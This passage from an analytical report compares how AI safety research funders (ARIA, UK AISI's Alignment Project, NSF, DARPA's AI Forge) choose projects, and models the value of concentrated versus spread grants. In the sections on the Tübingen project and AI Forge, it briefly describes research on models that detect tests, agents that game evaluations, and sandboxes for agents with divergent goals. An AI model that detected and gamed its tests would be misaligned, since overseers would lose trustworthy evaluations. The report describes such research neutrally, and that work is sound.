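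Alignment has a similar structure, because people want a capable system to report what it knows and act on their behalf, but often can't check whether it has. Bergemann and Morris want to work out which rules around AI systems would make good behaviour a system's best strategy. They will also study memory design, which has no close equivalent among people. A company that wants to sell a secret has to show it to the buyer first, and a human buyer who declines to pay still knows the secret. An AI system acting for the buyer could inspect the secret, report whether it was worth the price, and then forget it.

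But mechanism design may be a poor fit for neural networks. The auction works because bidders have reasonably stable preferences and can tell what serves them. A model may have no stable preferences, or its designers may have misjudged the ones it has, in which case a reward or penalty could have no effect or the wrong one. The project is also modelling how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, which could help show when mechanism design applies.

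Eva Silverstein, the physicist on the list, and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, are working on the training process itself. Training a neural network means adjusting a huge number of settings until the network makes few errors. The usual methods behave roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball comes to rest in some valley, but it is hard to predict which one, and networks from two different valleys could do equally well in training and then behave differently in use. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, devised Energy Conserving Descent, a method in which the ball never loses energy and so keeps moving. Its movement follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape.

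Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether this works on modern models at a useful scale, and whether it can steer training towards complicated solutions that do what people intended and away from simple ones that do not. The second goal is much more ambitious because somebody first has to find a measurable difference between the valleys that contain well-behaved networks and those that do not. Knowing how likely a network is to end up in each valley is not enough to distinguish them.

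In a more experimental project, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen are studying how well models can detect that they are being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues had raised this worry about safety tests. The grant pays five researchers to work full time for two years (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Knowing when models recognise a test could help evaluators improve the tests that companies already use.

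Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two further projects. In one, Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous system. In the other, John Duchi leads a team with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari to study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

By their leaders' main discipline, two of these six projects are in machine learning and one each is in economics, physics, statistics and management science. That is a wide spread, but AISI picked three of the six to show the range of its portfolio, so the full 60 may be less varied.

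### The argument for spreading the money

The main argument for a broad call is that nobody knows which agenda will work. OpenAI makes this argument when explaining its grant, saying that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable". A breakthrough in AI could change the alignment problem, and methods that work well today might not work on more capable systems. OpenAI therefore wants someone to fund "uncorrelated" research, which would still be useful if today's dominant methods fail.

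A second success may be worth much less than the first, which would be a reason to spread money across projects. If every pound did equal good, uncertainty alone would not be a reason to do so. Suppose one working method is enough, and ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of finding one. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each project has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, all of them fail. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%, because half the time all ten fail together. If the ten projects form two groups of five that rely on separate assumptions, the chance rises to about 56%. So a funder that wants at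 least one success should care more about how many different assumptions its projects depend on than about how many projects it has.

This calculation favours breadth, but it takes each project's 10% chance as given. If an agenda needs £10m before it can produce anything, ten such agendas with £450,000 each may have almost no chance between them. The calculation also assumes that one method is enough. If safe AI turns out to need several methods, someone has to make them work together. ARIA planned to reward teams for building on one another's work, but none of AISI's five criteria does this.

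AISI puts more weight on a second argument, that other disciplines have tools alignment researchers haven't used. It told applicants that solving the problem would require expertise from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", so it wrote its research priorities as questions for particular disciplines. An economist, for example, could find a problem described in familiar terms. Marcelo Mattar, a cognitive scientist on the advisory board, makes a similar case for his own field in a statement AISI published. He expects the study of human intelligence to help with designing aligned AI and anticipating how AI will change human thinking.

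If returns diminish within each discipline, a broad call is a good way to spend money. The first few economists to study alignment may find results that are easy for them and new to everyone else, while one more machine-learning researcher joins thousands of others. The risk is that newcomers solve a simplified problem that suits their tools but leaves out what made the original hard. The 800 applications are only modest evidence for a broad call. They show that many researchers are willing to work on alignment if funded, but some may have relabelled existing work, and the number of applications doesn't show whether the applicants' tools will help.

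OpenAI's other argument is that companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a great deal of computing, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. Outside teams can follow a theoretical idea that doesn't suit any company's plans. This argument supports public funding for theory and other work that companies are likely to neglect. It gives much less support to a fund that spreads its grants over everything, including what the companies already do well.

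### How broad the call was

UK AISI's research priorities were the first limit on the call's breadth. *Our priority research areas* lists them roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. ARIA had made a similar judgement about a single agenda, but AISI chose several areas, so being wrong about any one of them would matter less.

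The list also covered some areas in more detail than others. AISI acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about using AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems, because its own researchers and their collaborators had worked on that. It asked readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance. Applicants may have done so anyway, since a question that comes with subproblems and background reading is much easier to answer in six weeks than one without them. Applicants also had to choose the priority area closest to their proposal on the application form.

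Still, AISI steered applicants only gently. It said it would fund good ideas outside its list, and it pointed applicants to other lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It also said it had no preference between theory and experiment. A researcher who thought AISI's priorities were mistaken could say so in a proposal and still have some chance of winning funding, unlike an ARIA applicant who thought ARIA's thesis was mistaken.

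The possibility that the portfolio leans towards theory is harder to dismiss. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the research agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". Two of the seven advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the Alignment Project for seeking provable guarantees. If these descriptions fit the portfolio, many of its projects assume, as Safeguarded AI does, that people can prove something useful about the safety of advanced AI. The proofs would be of different kinds, and some could succeed where others failed. But if mathematical approaches failed in general, both British programmes would suffer at once, much like the projects with a common assumption in the calculation above.

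The six projects are somewhat reassuring on this point because they could fail for quite different reasons. Bergemann and Morris's project depends on AI systems responding to incentives. Silverstein and Ganguli's depends on a link between where training ends up and how a model behaves. The Tübingen team's project depends on neither, and it could teach the team something useful even if every attempted proof failed.

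The call was less open to newcomers than its invitation suggested. In practice, the fund seems to have been more open to new disciplines than to new researchers. AISI's fifth criterion was a track record, and AISI warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. A distinguished economist can meet that standard with work in economics, but a talented programmer with an original idea and no publications probably can't.

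Grant size was the firmest limit on what applicants could propose. The AI Security Institute said the coalition might consider projects costing more than £1m, but it reported that the coalition's 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m. At an illustrative £100,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, £1m would pay for five people for two years. That is enough to develop a theory or run a careful set of experiments, and teams could add money from other funders if they declared it. But £1m would not pay for a shared set of tools like ARIA's, whose platform alone had a budget of £14.2m. Applicants could propose almost any idea about alignment, as long as a small team could make progress on it within about two years.

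## The US National Science Foundation and the case for open peer review

The American programme was the first of the three to invite proposals. In February 2023, more than two years before the Alignment Project opened, NSF offered $20m for research on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", meaning any system with machine-learning components, from self-driving cars to chatbots. NSF asked researchers for ideas and had other researchers judge them, as it does for its other grants. It had no thesis of its own about how to make such systems safe. The process was open in that any eligible researcher could propose any idea that fitted the call, but the reviews are confidential.

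### What applicants had to show

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, made much the same complaint about testing that Dalrymple later made at ARIA, but drew a more modest conclusion. It said that proving a learned component safe for every possible input might be impossible, so researchers would often have to establish safety on data generated from realistic but pessimistic conditions. Applicants could offer proofs or rigorous experiments.

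Applicants had to define in plain English what "safe" meant for the whole system, precisely enough for someone to check. They had to list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe. They also needed a technique for measuring how far the system met that definition, and a plan to validate the technique. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of the required sections.

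One winning project, at the University of Pennsylvania, shows what such a proposal might contain. It uses "conformal" methods. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from nearby people, and engineers have measured its error in 999 trials and sorted the errors from smallest to largest. If the next case arises in the same way as the trials did, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so there is a 99% chance that it is no larger than the 990th error from the trials. The robot can then add the 990th error to the distance it keeps from people.

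This method doesn't require a world model, so it takes much less work than ARIA's approach, but its guarantee is weaker. If the engineers ran all their trials in daylight, the guarantee doesn't apply at night, and NSF's rules would have required them to state daylight as an assumption. A 1% failure rate is also high for a robot that makes thousands of estimates a day.

NSF excluded projects that applied machine learning without studying its safety, and projects that made a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That probably ruled out most work on "jailbreaks", the prompts people write to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

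Alignment was a small part of the call's scope. The officials' list of undesirable behaviours includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a good short description of misalignment. It also includes prediction errors, crashes and unjustified confidence, and an applicant could win a grant for work on any of these.

NSF planned to spend $10m after each of two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. It offered up to five "Foundation" grants per deadline, worth at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four "Synergy" grants, worth at most $1.5m over four years. Synergy teams had to experiment on an actual learning-enabled system. The largest grants were somewhat bigger than AISI's and could last twice as long, which suits a university that wants to train doctoral students in a new subject.

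### How merit review works

A proposal goes first to a Program Officer, a scientist, engineer or educator who works at NSF. The Program Officer usually asks three to ten outside experts in the proposal's fields to review it. Applicants can suggest reviewers or name people they would prefer NSF not ask.

Reviewers judge every NSF proposal on its intellectual merit, or how far the work could advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, or how far it could benefit society. A proposal needs both. For this programme, reviewers also judged the safety plan and the plan to validate it. Reviewers give each proposal a rating and explain it. The Program Officer considers their advice and makes a recommendation, which a Division Director acts on. NSF aims to tell applicants the result within six months.

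NSF reviewers only advise, and the NSF official who picks them can make a recommendation that differs from theirs. This gives officials more power than the phrase "peer review" suggests, but they use it to judge proposals one at a time, with the experts' written opinions to consult. ARIA's Programme Director, by contrast, chose an agenda before seeing any proposals.

NSF also sends every applicant the reviews word for word, without the reviewers' names, and explains its decision. This makes an arbitrary decision harder to hide and gives newcomers advice from several specialists. If NSF met its six-month target after the first deadline, a rejected applicant had about seven weeks to use that advice before the second deadline.

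### What the private partners could decide

Open Philanthropy, which backed the programme alongside Good Ventures, recommended a grant of $5m, a quarter of the announced $20m, for NSF to pass on to researchers. It classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

The partners may have had some influence on the call itself. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the announcement followed a year of negotiation. It also describes the call as broad, "as is common" for NSF.

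The partners had very little influence after the call was published. They could observe the review process and see proposals, panel summaries and unsigned reviews, and they would receive each project's annual and final reports, but NSF made the award decisions. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even unpaid or by writing a letter of support. The Alignment Project's funders had more influence because they could score proposals by their own criteria.

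This arrangement gave a foundation worried about advanced AI access to NSF's reviewers and to thousands of university researchers who might never have applied to a foundation. The foundation accepted the risk that the reviewers would prefer projects that had little to do with advanced AI.

### What the reviewers chose

NSF awarded $10.9m to 11 projects in the first round, an average of just under $1m each. Sources give different dates for the awards. *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024) is dated June 2024, but the University of Pennsylvania's *Faculty from ASSET and GRASP awarded inaugural grants* places the awards in the year the programme debuted, 2023. The university's account is more reliable because its staff won two of the grants, and the June date probably comes from a republished article.

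The table sorts the 11 projects by subject, using NSF's summaries. Some could fit under more than one heading.

| Main subject | Projects | Lead universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 6 | Princeton, Virginia Tech, Pennsylvania, Illinois, Virginia, Nebraska |
| General methods for machine learning | 3 | Wisconsin, Michigan, Pennsylvania |
| Generative or general-purpose AI | 2 | Harvard, UCLA |

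The Harvard team is developing checks and fail-safes to give mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The UCLA team is working on ways to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences, and names alignment with human values as an aim.

The three general projects could help with either kind of system. The Michigan team, for example, studies distributional reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to earn the highest average reward, while the distributional kind estimates the whole range of possible rewards. Engineers can then distinguish a driver who is always a little slow from one who is usually fast but occasionally crashes. That would be useful in a car, and possibly in an AI agent with access to a company's computers.

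Most of the other projects are about machines in the physical world. The Virginia team tests autonomous-vehicle software in rare but realistic situations until it fails, then strengthens the software against those situations. The Nebraska team tests its methods on small-scale autonomous vehicles, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

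The second round funded at least one more project on general-purpose AI. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that the University of Illinois won $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify the safety of foundation models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. Another award went to a collaboration that includes Georgia Tech, whose share was $400,000. According to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, that team will use control theory and formal methods to make autonomous machines safer.

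Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. NSF's first round totalled nearly as much, but its two projects on general-purpose AI would account for only about $2m of that if they were of average size.

Applicants had to define safety precisely for a whole system. This made the proposals more rigorous, but it favoured systems whose safety was already easy to define, and may have steered the programme towards cars and power grids. An engineer can define safety for a car by saying that it must stay a certain distance from pedestrians. Safety is much harder to define for an assistant that gives medical advice, writes software and argues about history.

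Some of the projects also resemble parts of ARIA's gatekeeper. The Princeton team is building a supervisor that watches a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary. The Illinois team calls its system "Data-enabled Simplex", after an older engineering design that, like the gatekeeper, relies on a trusted backup controller. The Virginia Tech team works on power systems, the setting ARIA later named for a possible demonstration. So an open call had funded work close to guaranteed safe AI, at least for narrow systems, before ARIA launched a programme for it. But NSF did not ask these teams to write their models in a common language, which was the part of ARIA's plan that most needed a coordinator.

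### The case for leaving the choice to researchers

At ARIA and AISI, staff decided which areas of research mattered most, whereas NSF's staff mainly needed to know who the experts were. When a proposal relied on control theory, control theorists could judge whether the mathematics was sound and whether somebody had already done the proposed work. Using several reviewers also reduces the influence of any one person's enthusiasm or grudge.

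Peer review protects best against bad work within a field. It helps less in choosing between fields, because a control theorist is not especially well placed to say whether control theory will make advanced AI safe. NSF could in principle have approved 11 projects that were each excellent by their own field's standards without anyone asking whether those were the right fields. More proposals also come from large fields, so an open call tends to reproduce the existing discipline, including its neglect of newer problems. Peer reviewers also have a mixed record of predicting which projects will succeed, though every funder that judges proposals faces this problem to some degree.

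The low barrier for university researchers is a stronger point in NSF's favour. They needed no preliminary application and no outside money, which ARIA had required for its machine-learning work. NSF prohibited applicants from even volunteering a contribution. Community colleges could apply, and an institution could submit any number of proposals. A 15-page project description takes far longer to write than AISI's 500-word statement, but American academics write such descriptions regularly and their universities know how to handle the grants.

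Only American universities, colleges and research non-profits could apply, so the call excluded start-ups and nearly all foreign researchers, whom AISI welcomed. NSF's design works well if most of the people who could make AI safe are already at American universities.

NSF also spread its money across teams. An investigator could join only one proposal per deadline and hold a leading role in at most two awards over the programme. Grant-holders were to meet every year, and NSF encouraged their students to come. NSF said it wanted to create a community of researchers, and that community may be worth as much as the individual results. A student who spends three years learning to define and test the safety of a robot could later apply that training to other AI systems.

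### Would they have done the work anyway?

Researchers are good at describing their existing work in terms a funder likes. Engineers have studied the safety of aircraft and power grids for decades, and much of that work would meet a definition of safety that covers robustness, reliability and resilience to rare events. A sceptic could therefore say that NSF paid researchers to add the word "safe" to their titles and continue the work they were already doing.

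The award abstract for the Georgia Tech collaboration, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, includes a long sentence about the limits of fixed test sets that matches one in NSF's call, except that "high-stakes" is changed to "complex". This is poor evidence about the research itself, because good applicants also borrow a funder's wording to show that they have read the call. But it does mean that we can learn very little from safety language in a proposal.

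NSF tried to stop applicants from relabelling unrelated work as safety research. It excluded proposals that treated safety as a by-product of accuracy, which ruled out the most obvious cases, and a team with no real safety plan would have had trouble writing the required sections. But reviewers could not use these rules to identify a control engineer who sincerely worked on safety and would have done the same project with another grant.

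The best reply is that grants should be judged by which projects would exist without the money, not by the engineer's career. A team that has always worked on safe control might use a grant to hire two more students, or to study learned components when it would otherwise have studied simpler ones. Either would be new safety research even if the engineer's interests hadn't changed, and experienced people may do it better than newcomers.

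The strength of this reply depends on how many of the 11 projects would have gone ahead anyway, and nobody seems to have published that figure. If half would have, NSF paid about $2m for each additional project, which might still be reasonable. If nine in ten would have, it paid about $10m for each, which is hard to defend. NSF could investigate this by following applicants who narrowly missed an award. If most of them found other money and did the same research, the sceptic is largely right.

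The reply does not answer a separate complaint, that the work could be new and useful but have little to do with alignment. A method that keeps a delivery robot away from pedestrians can be valuable without helping anyone detect whether a language model is hiding its intentions. This is not a failure for NSF, which wanted safer systems of every kind, but it gives a funder concerned mainly with very capable AI a good reason to define the subject more narrowly.

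### AI Forge

NSF has since archived the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and the US government has moved towards a narrower design. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a technology programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (keeping AI systems working under attack). DARPA would lead the programme in collaboration with NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

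DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), came partly out of a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. According to NSF, it sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of three subjects.

Several of the challenges are about alignment. One is to build secure "sandboxes" that contain an AI agent on the assumption that its goals may differ from its operator's. This is close to AISI's first priority question, on how to stop a dangerous action that a system attempts. Another is to build models that recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and stop to ask a person for guidance. A third concerns agents that learn to recognise a test and "game" it, the problem that the Tübingen team is studying for AISI. DARPA also made attacks by adversaries a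 third of the programme, after NSF had excluded them from its own in 2023.

DARPA argues that companies neglect these challenges because the work has no immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for some of the challenges, such as keeping an agent from leaking data between classification levels, but less so for control in general, since companies that sell AI agents have a strong commercial reason to want them to obey.

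DARPA's request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which the consultancy Everglade has republished, describes projects led by US universities that would last up to a year and cost from $750,000 to "$3M or higher". A non-profit was to administer the programme. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that operates the programme's website, a non-profit called Riverside Research handles applications and contracts, and the lower limit for the first round is $1.5m.

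| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any safety property of a learning-enabled system | One of 15 listed challenges |
| Who could lead a project | US universities, colleges and research non-profits | US universities and military academies |
| Proposals per institution | No limit | One |
| First application | 15-page project description | Five-page abstract |
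| Largest grant | $1.5m over up to four years | $1.5m over one year, plus computing |
| Who chooses | NSF staff, advised by outside experts | A Governing Council, after a "Pitch Day" |

The limit of one proposal per university saves reviewers a great deal of reading, but it moves much of the selection inside universities, where seniority may count for more than the idea. A university with ten good AI groups has to pick one of them before the Governing Council sees anything, and its administration has to sign an endorsement of the application. If a university submits several proposals by mistake, only the first valid one counts.

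In return, the winners get access to the most advanced models and the computing power to study them, which NSF's earlier programme did not promise. That access makes AI Forge a better fit for research on general-purpose AI, much of which a university can't do with its own computers. The winners are also expected to release their results under permissive open-source licences.

AI Forge has started, but it was not yet funding research when its first call closed. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The Department of War (formerly Department of Defense) put AI Forge's funding at $40m, twice what NSF announced in 2023, in a statement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. That would pay for 26 projects at the first-round limit if none of it went on computing or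 administration.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. The second list, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of 15. It adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which covers how to check scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. It also includes a challenge on controlling AI systems that do their own research.

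AI Forge falls between a focused programme and a broad open call. Applicants choose how to solve problems set by the government and its partners. A researcher who thinks interpretability is hopeless can apply to work on control instead. But an economist with an idea like Bergemann and Morris's would have to fit it under one of the listed challenges, find a university willing to submit it as its only entry that round, and show results within twelve months.

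## Whether one agenda gains more from a large sum

The three programmes offered winners very different sums. The table compares the largest award each programme planned or allowed with its total fund, and gives the average award.

| | Total | Largest award | Largest as a share of the total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | £18m, planned for the machine-learning area | 18 ÷ 59 = 31% | Theory projects only: £3.5m ÷ 22 = about £159,000 |
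| Alignment Project | £27m | £1m, the usual ceiling | 1 ÷ 27 = 4% | £27m ÷ 60 = £450,000 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first awards | $10.9m | $1.5m, the ceiling | 1.5 ÷ 10.9 = 14% | $10.9m ÷ 11 = about $1m |

NSF's share is high mainly because $10.9m is a small total. Its largest possible grant was 7.5% of the $20m it offered over two rounds. ARIA planned the £18m award but never made it. Without it, ARIA's largest recipients would probably have been the three to six platform teams, averaging £2.4m to £4.7m each, or 4% to 8% of the programme.

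ARIA backed a single agenda, yet it seems to have made smaller theory grants than the broad call did. Its average of £159,000 is only an estimate. The £3.5m used to calculate it was ARIA's ceiling for the first year, including VAT, and some of the 22 projects on ARIA's list may have joined for a second phase, for which ARIA budgeted another £1.9m. Dividing both sums among all 22 projects gives about £245,000 each, still well below AISI's £450,000. But the first phase lasted only about a year and AISI's projects can last two, so the gap in yearly funding is smaller than the gap between these averages.

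The theory grants also varied widely in size. The three that went to Oxford were worth £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000, according to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. If the total was £3.5m, the other 19 projects averaged about £130,000.

ARIA wanted the theorists who received these small grants to produce a single "dissertation-length" definition of the programme's languages together, and planned to choose one theorist as its lead author for the second phase. It did not expect any one team to know all the mathematics involved. The size of each grant therefore doesn't show whether an agenda has enough money, because any threshold applies to the agenda's total funding. Twenty-two small grants might pay for one language or for separate fragments of one.

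### A worked example with a threshold

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose a funder has £60m and ten agendas to choose from, each with an independent 20% chance of being sound. An agenda succeeds if it is sound and receives at least the threshold amount; otherwise it produces nothing. If the funder gives n agendas at least that amount, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

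| Threshold for each agenda | Agendas that £60m can fund in full | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| £6m | 10 | 89% |
| £10m | 6 | 74% |
| £20m | 3 | 49% |
| £30m | 2 | 36% |
| More than £30m, up to £60m | 1 | 20% |

With a £20m threshold, a funder that backs three agendas has a 49% chance of at least one success. If it spreads the money over all ten, each agenda gets £6m and the funder has no chance of a success. With a £6m threshold, funding all ten is the best plan and gives an 89% chance, while backing three still gives 49%.

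In this example, increasing returns favour putting everything into one agenda only if the threshold is more than half the budget. Otherwise the funder does best by funding as many agendas as it can up to the threshold, and any money it gives an agenda beyond that is wasted.

Safeguarded AI had almost exactly this budget and one agenda. Increasing returns alone would justify that only if guaranteed safe AI needed more than about £30m before it produced anything. There is some reason to think so, because ARIA thought the agenda's parts needed one another and planned calls worth £53.9m. But Dalrymple also thought the tools, the machine learning and the applications would each be valuable alone, which suggests that some useful results would cost much less.

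In practice the funder doesn't know the threshold. Suppose it thinks £6m and £20m are equally likely. Spreading the money over ten agendas then gives a 45% chance of a success, and backing three gives 49%. Giving £20m each to two agendas and £6m each to three more does slightly better. This costs £58m and gives a 52% chance, because the two large grants succeed fairly often if the threshold is high, and all five agendas have a chance if it is low. The difference is small, and it would reverse with other invented numbers. Still, the example gives a government a reason to run a focused programme and a broad call at the same time, as Britain did.

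### What the assumptions do

The 20% figure applies to every agenda equally. Suppose instead that the funder has good reason to think one agenda has a 50% chance of success and the rest have 20%. With a £20m threshold, backing only the favourite gives a 50% chance of at least one success, while backing it along with two ordinary agendas gives 68%. A strong favourite should therefore change which agendas the funder picks, but it is a weak reason to pick only one.

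Spreading money across agendas helps less if they tend to fail together, as with the projects that shared an assumption in the discussion of the Alignment Project. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a common flaw makes all ten agendas fail, and that each otherwise has a 40% chance of success. Each agenda still has a 20% chance overall. But with a £6m threshold, funding all ten gives a 50% chance of at least one success instead of 89%, while funding three gives 39% instead of 49%, so spreading is still better but by a much smaller margin.

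Assuming a sharp threshold exaggerates both the penalty for spreading money too thinly and the waste in concentrating it. A real agenda with half the money it needs will usually produce something. An agenda with twice what it needs might finish sooner or produce a tool that ordinary engineers can use, and a government worried about how fast AI companies are moving might pay a lot to get results a year earlier.

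The example also assumes that one sound agenda is enough. If safe AI needs two, the chance of getting them is 62% when the funder can pay for all ten agendas and 10% when it can pay for three. Someone who expects a safe system to combine several methods therefore has much more reason to worry about high thresholds than someone who expects one method to be enough.

### Small tests before large awards

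A funder facing a £20m threshold could also spend some of its budget finding out which agendas deserve the rest. Suppose it gives all ten a £2m pilot, which costs £20m in total, and then gives £20m each to the two that look best. If the pilots are uninformative, it is choosing two agendas at random and has a 36% chance of a success, which is lower than if it had skipped the pilots and backed three. If the pilots identify every sound agenda, it succeeds whenever at least one of the ten is sound, which is 89% of the time.

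Even fairly inaccurate pilots can be worth their cost. The funder's two chosen agendas each need only a 28% chance of being sound, up from 20%, to match the 49% chance of success from backing three at random. A poor test might pass 60% of sound agendas and 30% of unsound ones. An agenda that passed would then have a one in three chance of being sound, and the funder's overall chance of success would be about 54%.

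Staging is probably less useful than this suggests, because a funding threshold also makes pilots less informative. If an agenda produces nothing useful until it has £20m, a £2m pilot may produce nothing useful even when the agenda is sound. A small sample of grid modelling can't show that a complete gatekeeper would work, but it could show that one wouldn't, for instance if the mathematicians find that no language can express two kinds of model that the programme has to combine. A pilot works best when an agenda has a step that is cheap to try and that everything else depends on.

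ARIA called for theory proposals first because, it said, most of the programme's thesis depended on whether the theorists could make progress. The first year of theory would cost at most £3.5m, or 6% of the budget. If the mathematics had proved unworkable, ARIA could in principle have kept most of the other 94%, although it had to open the later calls before the theory was finished to complete the programme on time.

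The machine-learning area also had a pilot stage, though a less informative one. ARIA meant it partly to "derisk" the £18m award, but the teams were only planning the research and the organisation, so ARIA would learn whether anybody could run the work securely and much less about whether it would succeed. ARIA did ask applicants for the main award to choose a numerical measure for each of their four technical objectives, find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it, and predict how far the scores would rise over two years, taking account of general progress in AI. The existing scores and predictions would at least have let ARIA distinguish the team's contribution from improvements that would have happened anyway.

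ARIA could use its stages to decide whether to continue with guaranteed safe AI, but not to judge whether another agenda would have been a better use of the money, because it had no pilots of other agendas to compare. The Alignment Project is closer to the ten-pilot plan, with 60 small grants across many agendas. But pilots are worthwhile in the example only because the funder keeps two-thirds of its budget for the second stage. A broad call with a £1m ceiling has no second stage of that size, so somebody else would have to provide the £20m for an agenda that did well.

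### What studies of grant size have found

Researchers have studied how grant size relates to scientific output for decades, mostly outside AI. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) examined individual university researchers in three disciplines who were funded by the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada. They reasoned that large grants would be better only if impact grew faster than funding. They measured each researcher's impact over four years by the number of articles, the citations to those articles, the number of highly cited articles, and the citations to the most cited article. Researchers with more money had more impact, but the relationship was weak, and impact generally rose more slowly than funding. Researchers who also received money from the Canadian health research agency were no more productive than those who did not.

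Others have reported the same pattern. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) state their conclusion in their paper's title, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*. *Crowdfunding science* describes an analysis of grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, in which an investigator's productivity stopped rising at about $700,000 a year in direct costs.

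That figure gives a rough check on the alignment grants. It is about £520,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, which OpenAI gives as $7.5m and AISI as £5.6m. A £1m AISI grant spread over two years would be just below the plateau, even if a single investigator held it. An NSF grant of $1.5m over four years would be $375,000 a year, well below the plateau. ARIA's £18m award would have been worth about £9m a year to a whole organisation, so by this measure it would have been wasteful only if the organisation had fewer than about 17 lead investigators. Biomedical research and AI have different costs, so the exact number is not reliable here.

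There is also some evidence of a low threshold. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews studies of research groups, which generally find that groups need about five to eight members to reach critical mass. It reports no conclusive evidence of economies of scale beyond that size. A study of Norwegian microbiologists from 1992 to 1996 found no correlation between group size and productivity, and a later study of British research units found no relationship between size and performance.

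At the illustrative £100,000 per researcher per year used earlier, a group of five to eight would cost £1m to £1.6m over two years. AISI's usual ceiling only just covers a group of five for that period, and its average grant covers about two people. This matters little for a Stanford professor who already has a laboratory, but more for newcomers who have to build a group. If the finding carries over to alignment research, the Alignment Project's grants may be too small for some of the people it most wanted to attract.

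The most systematic overview is the literature review by Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*. They screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 of them thoroughly to see whether giving large shares of funding to a few elite scientists is better value than giving small shares to many. In a commentary for Research Professional News, they called the results "not clear-cut" and warned that many of the studies had conceptual weaknesses. A funder should therefore be fairly confident that doubling an already generous grant will not double a laboratory's papers, but much less confident about anything beyond that.

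Funders have been moving towards larger grants. *How large of a grant size is appropriate?* reports that the average grant in the main programme of China's National Natural Science Foundation rose from 0.18m yuan in 2001 to 0.72m in 2020, and cites increases in Denmark, Norway, Canada and the United States. Higher wages and prices must explain part of this growth, but funders may also believe in economies of scale that the studies of output have not confirmed.

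### Why citation counts may miss a threshold

All this evidence concerns how money is divided among teams, so it doesn't show whether the teams should share an agenda. ARIA's theory programme, for example, funds a single agenda through grants of the small size that Fortin and Currie favour.

Paper counts can also mislead when an agenda is useful only once the whole thing works. Its publications will rise smoothly with spending, while its usefulness stays near zero and then jumps. For example, a proof covering nine-tenths of the code in an operating-system core could have led to many papers by the time the money ran out, but an attacker could still break in through the last tenth. Citations to the unfinished proof would look much like citations to a finished one.

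Fortin and Currie partly addressed the worry that averages hide rare successes by looking at each researcher's most cited article as well as the total. But citations measure attention from other researchers, and an agenda that few people work on has few people to cite it. Four years is also a short time, and a study of seL4 over that period might have ended before anyone used it in a helicopter.

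Another limit is that a study of individual university researchers can't show what happens at £18m if none of them had anything like that much. It also can't easily separate the effect of money from the reasons that some people got more of it. Funders tend to give larger grants to researchers they already think are good, which should make large grants look more productive than they are. This makes the finding of diminishing returns more convincing. But some researchers get large grants because their equipment is expensive, and they would publish less per dollar however well they spent the money.

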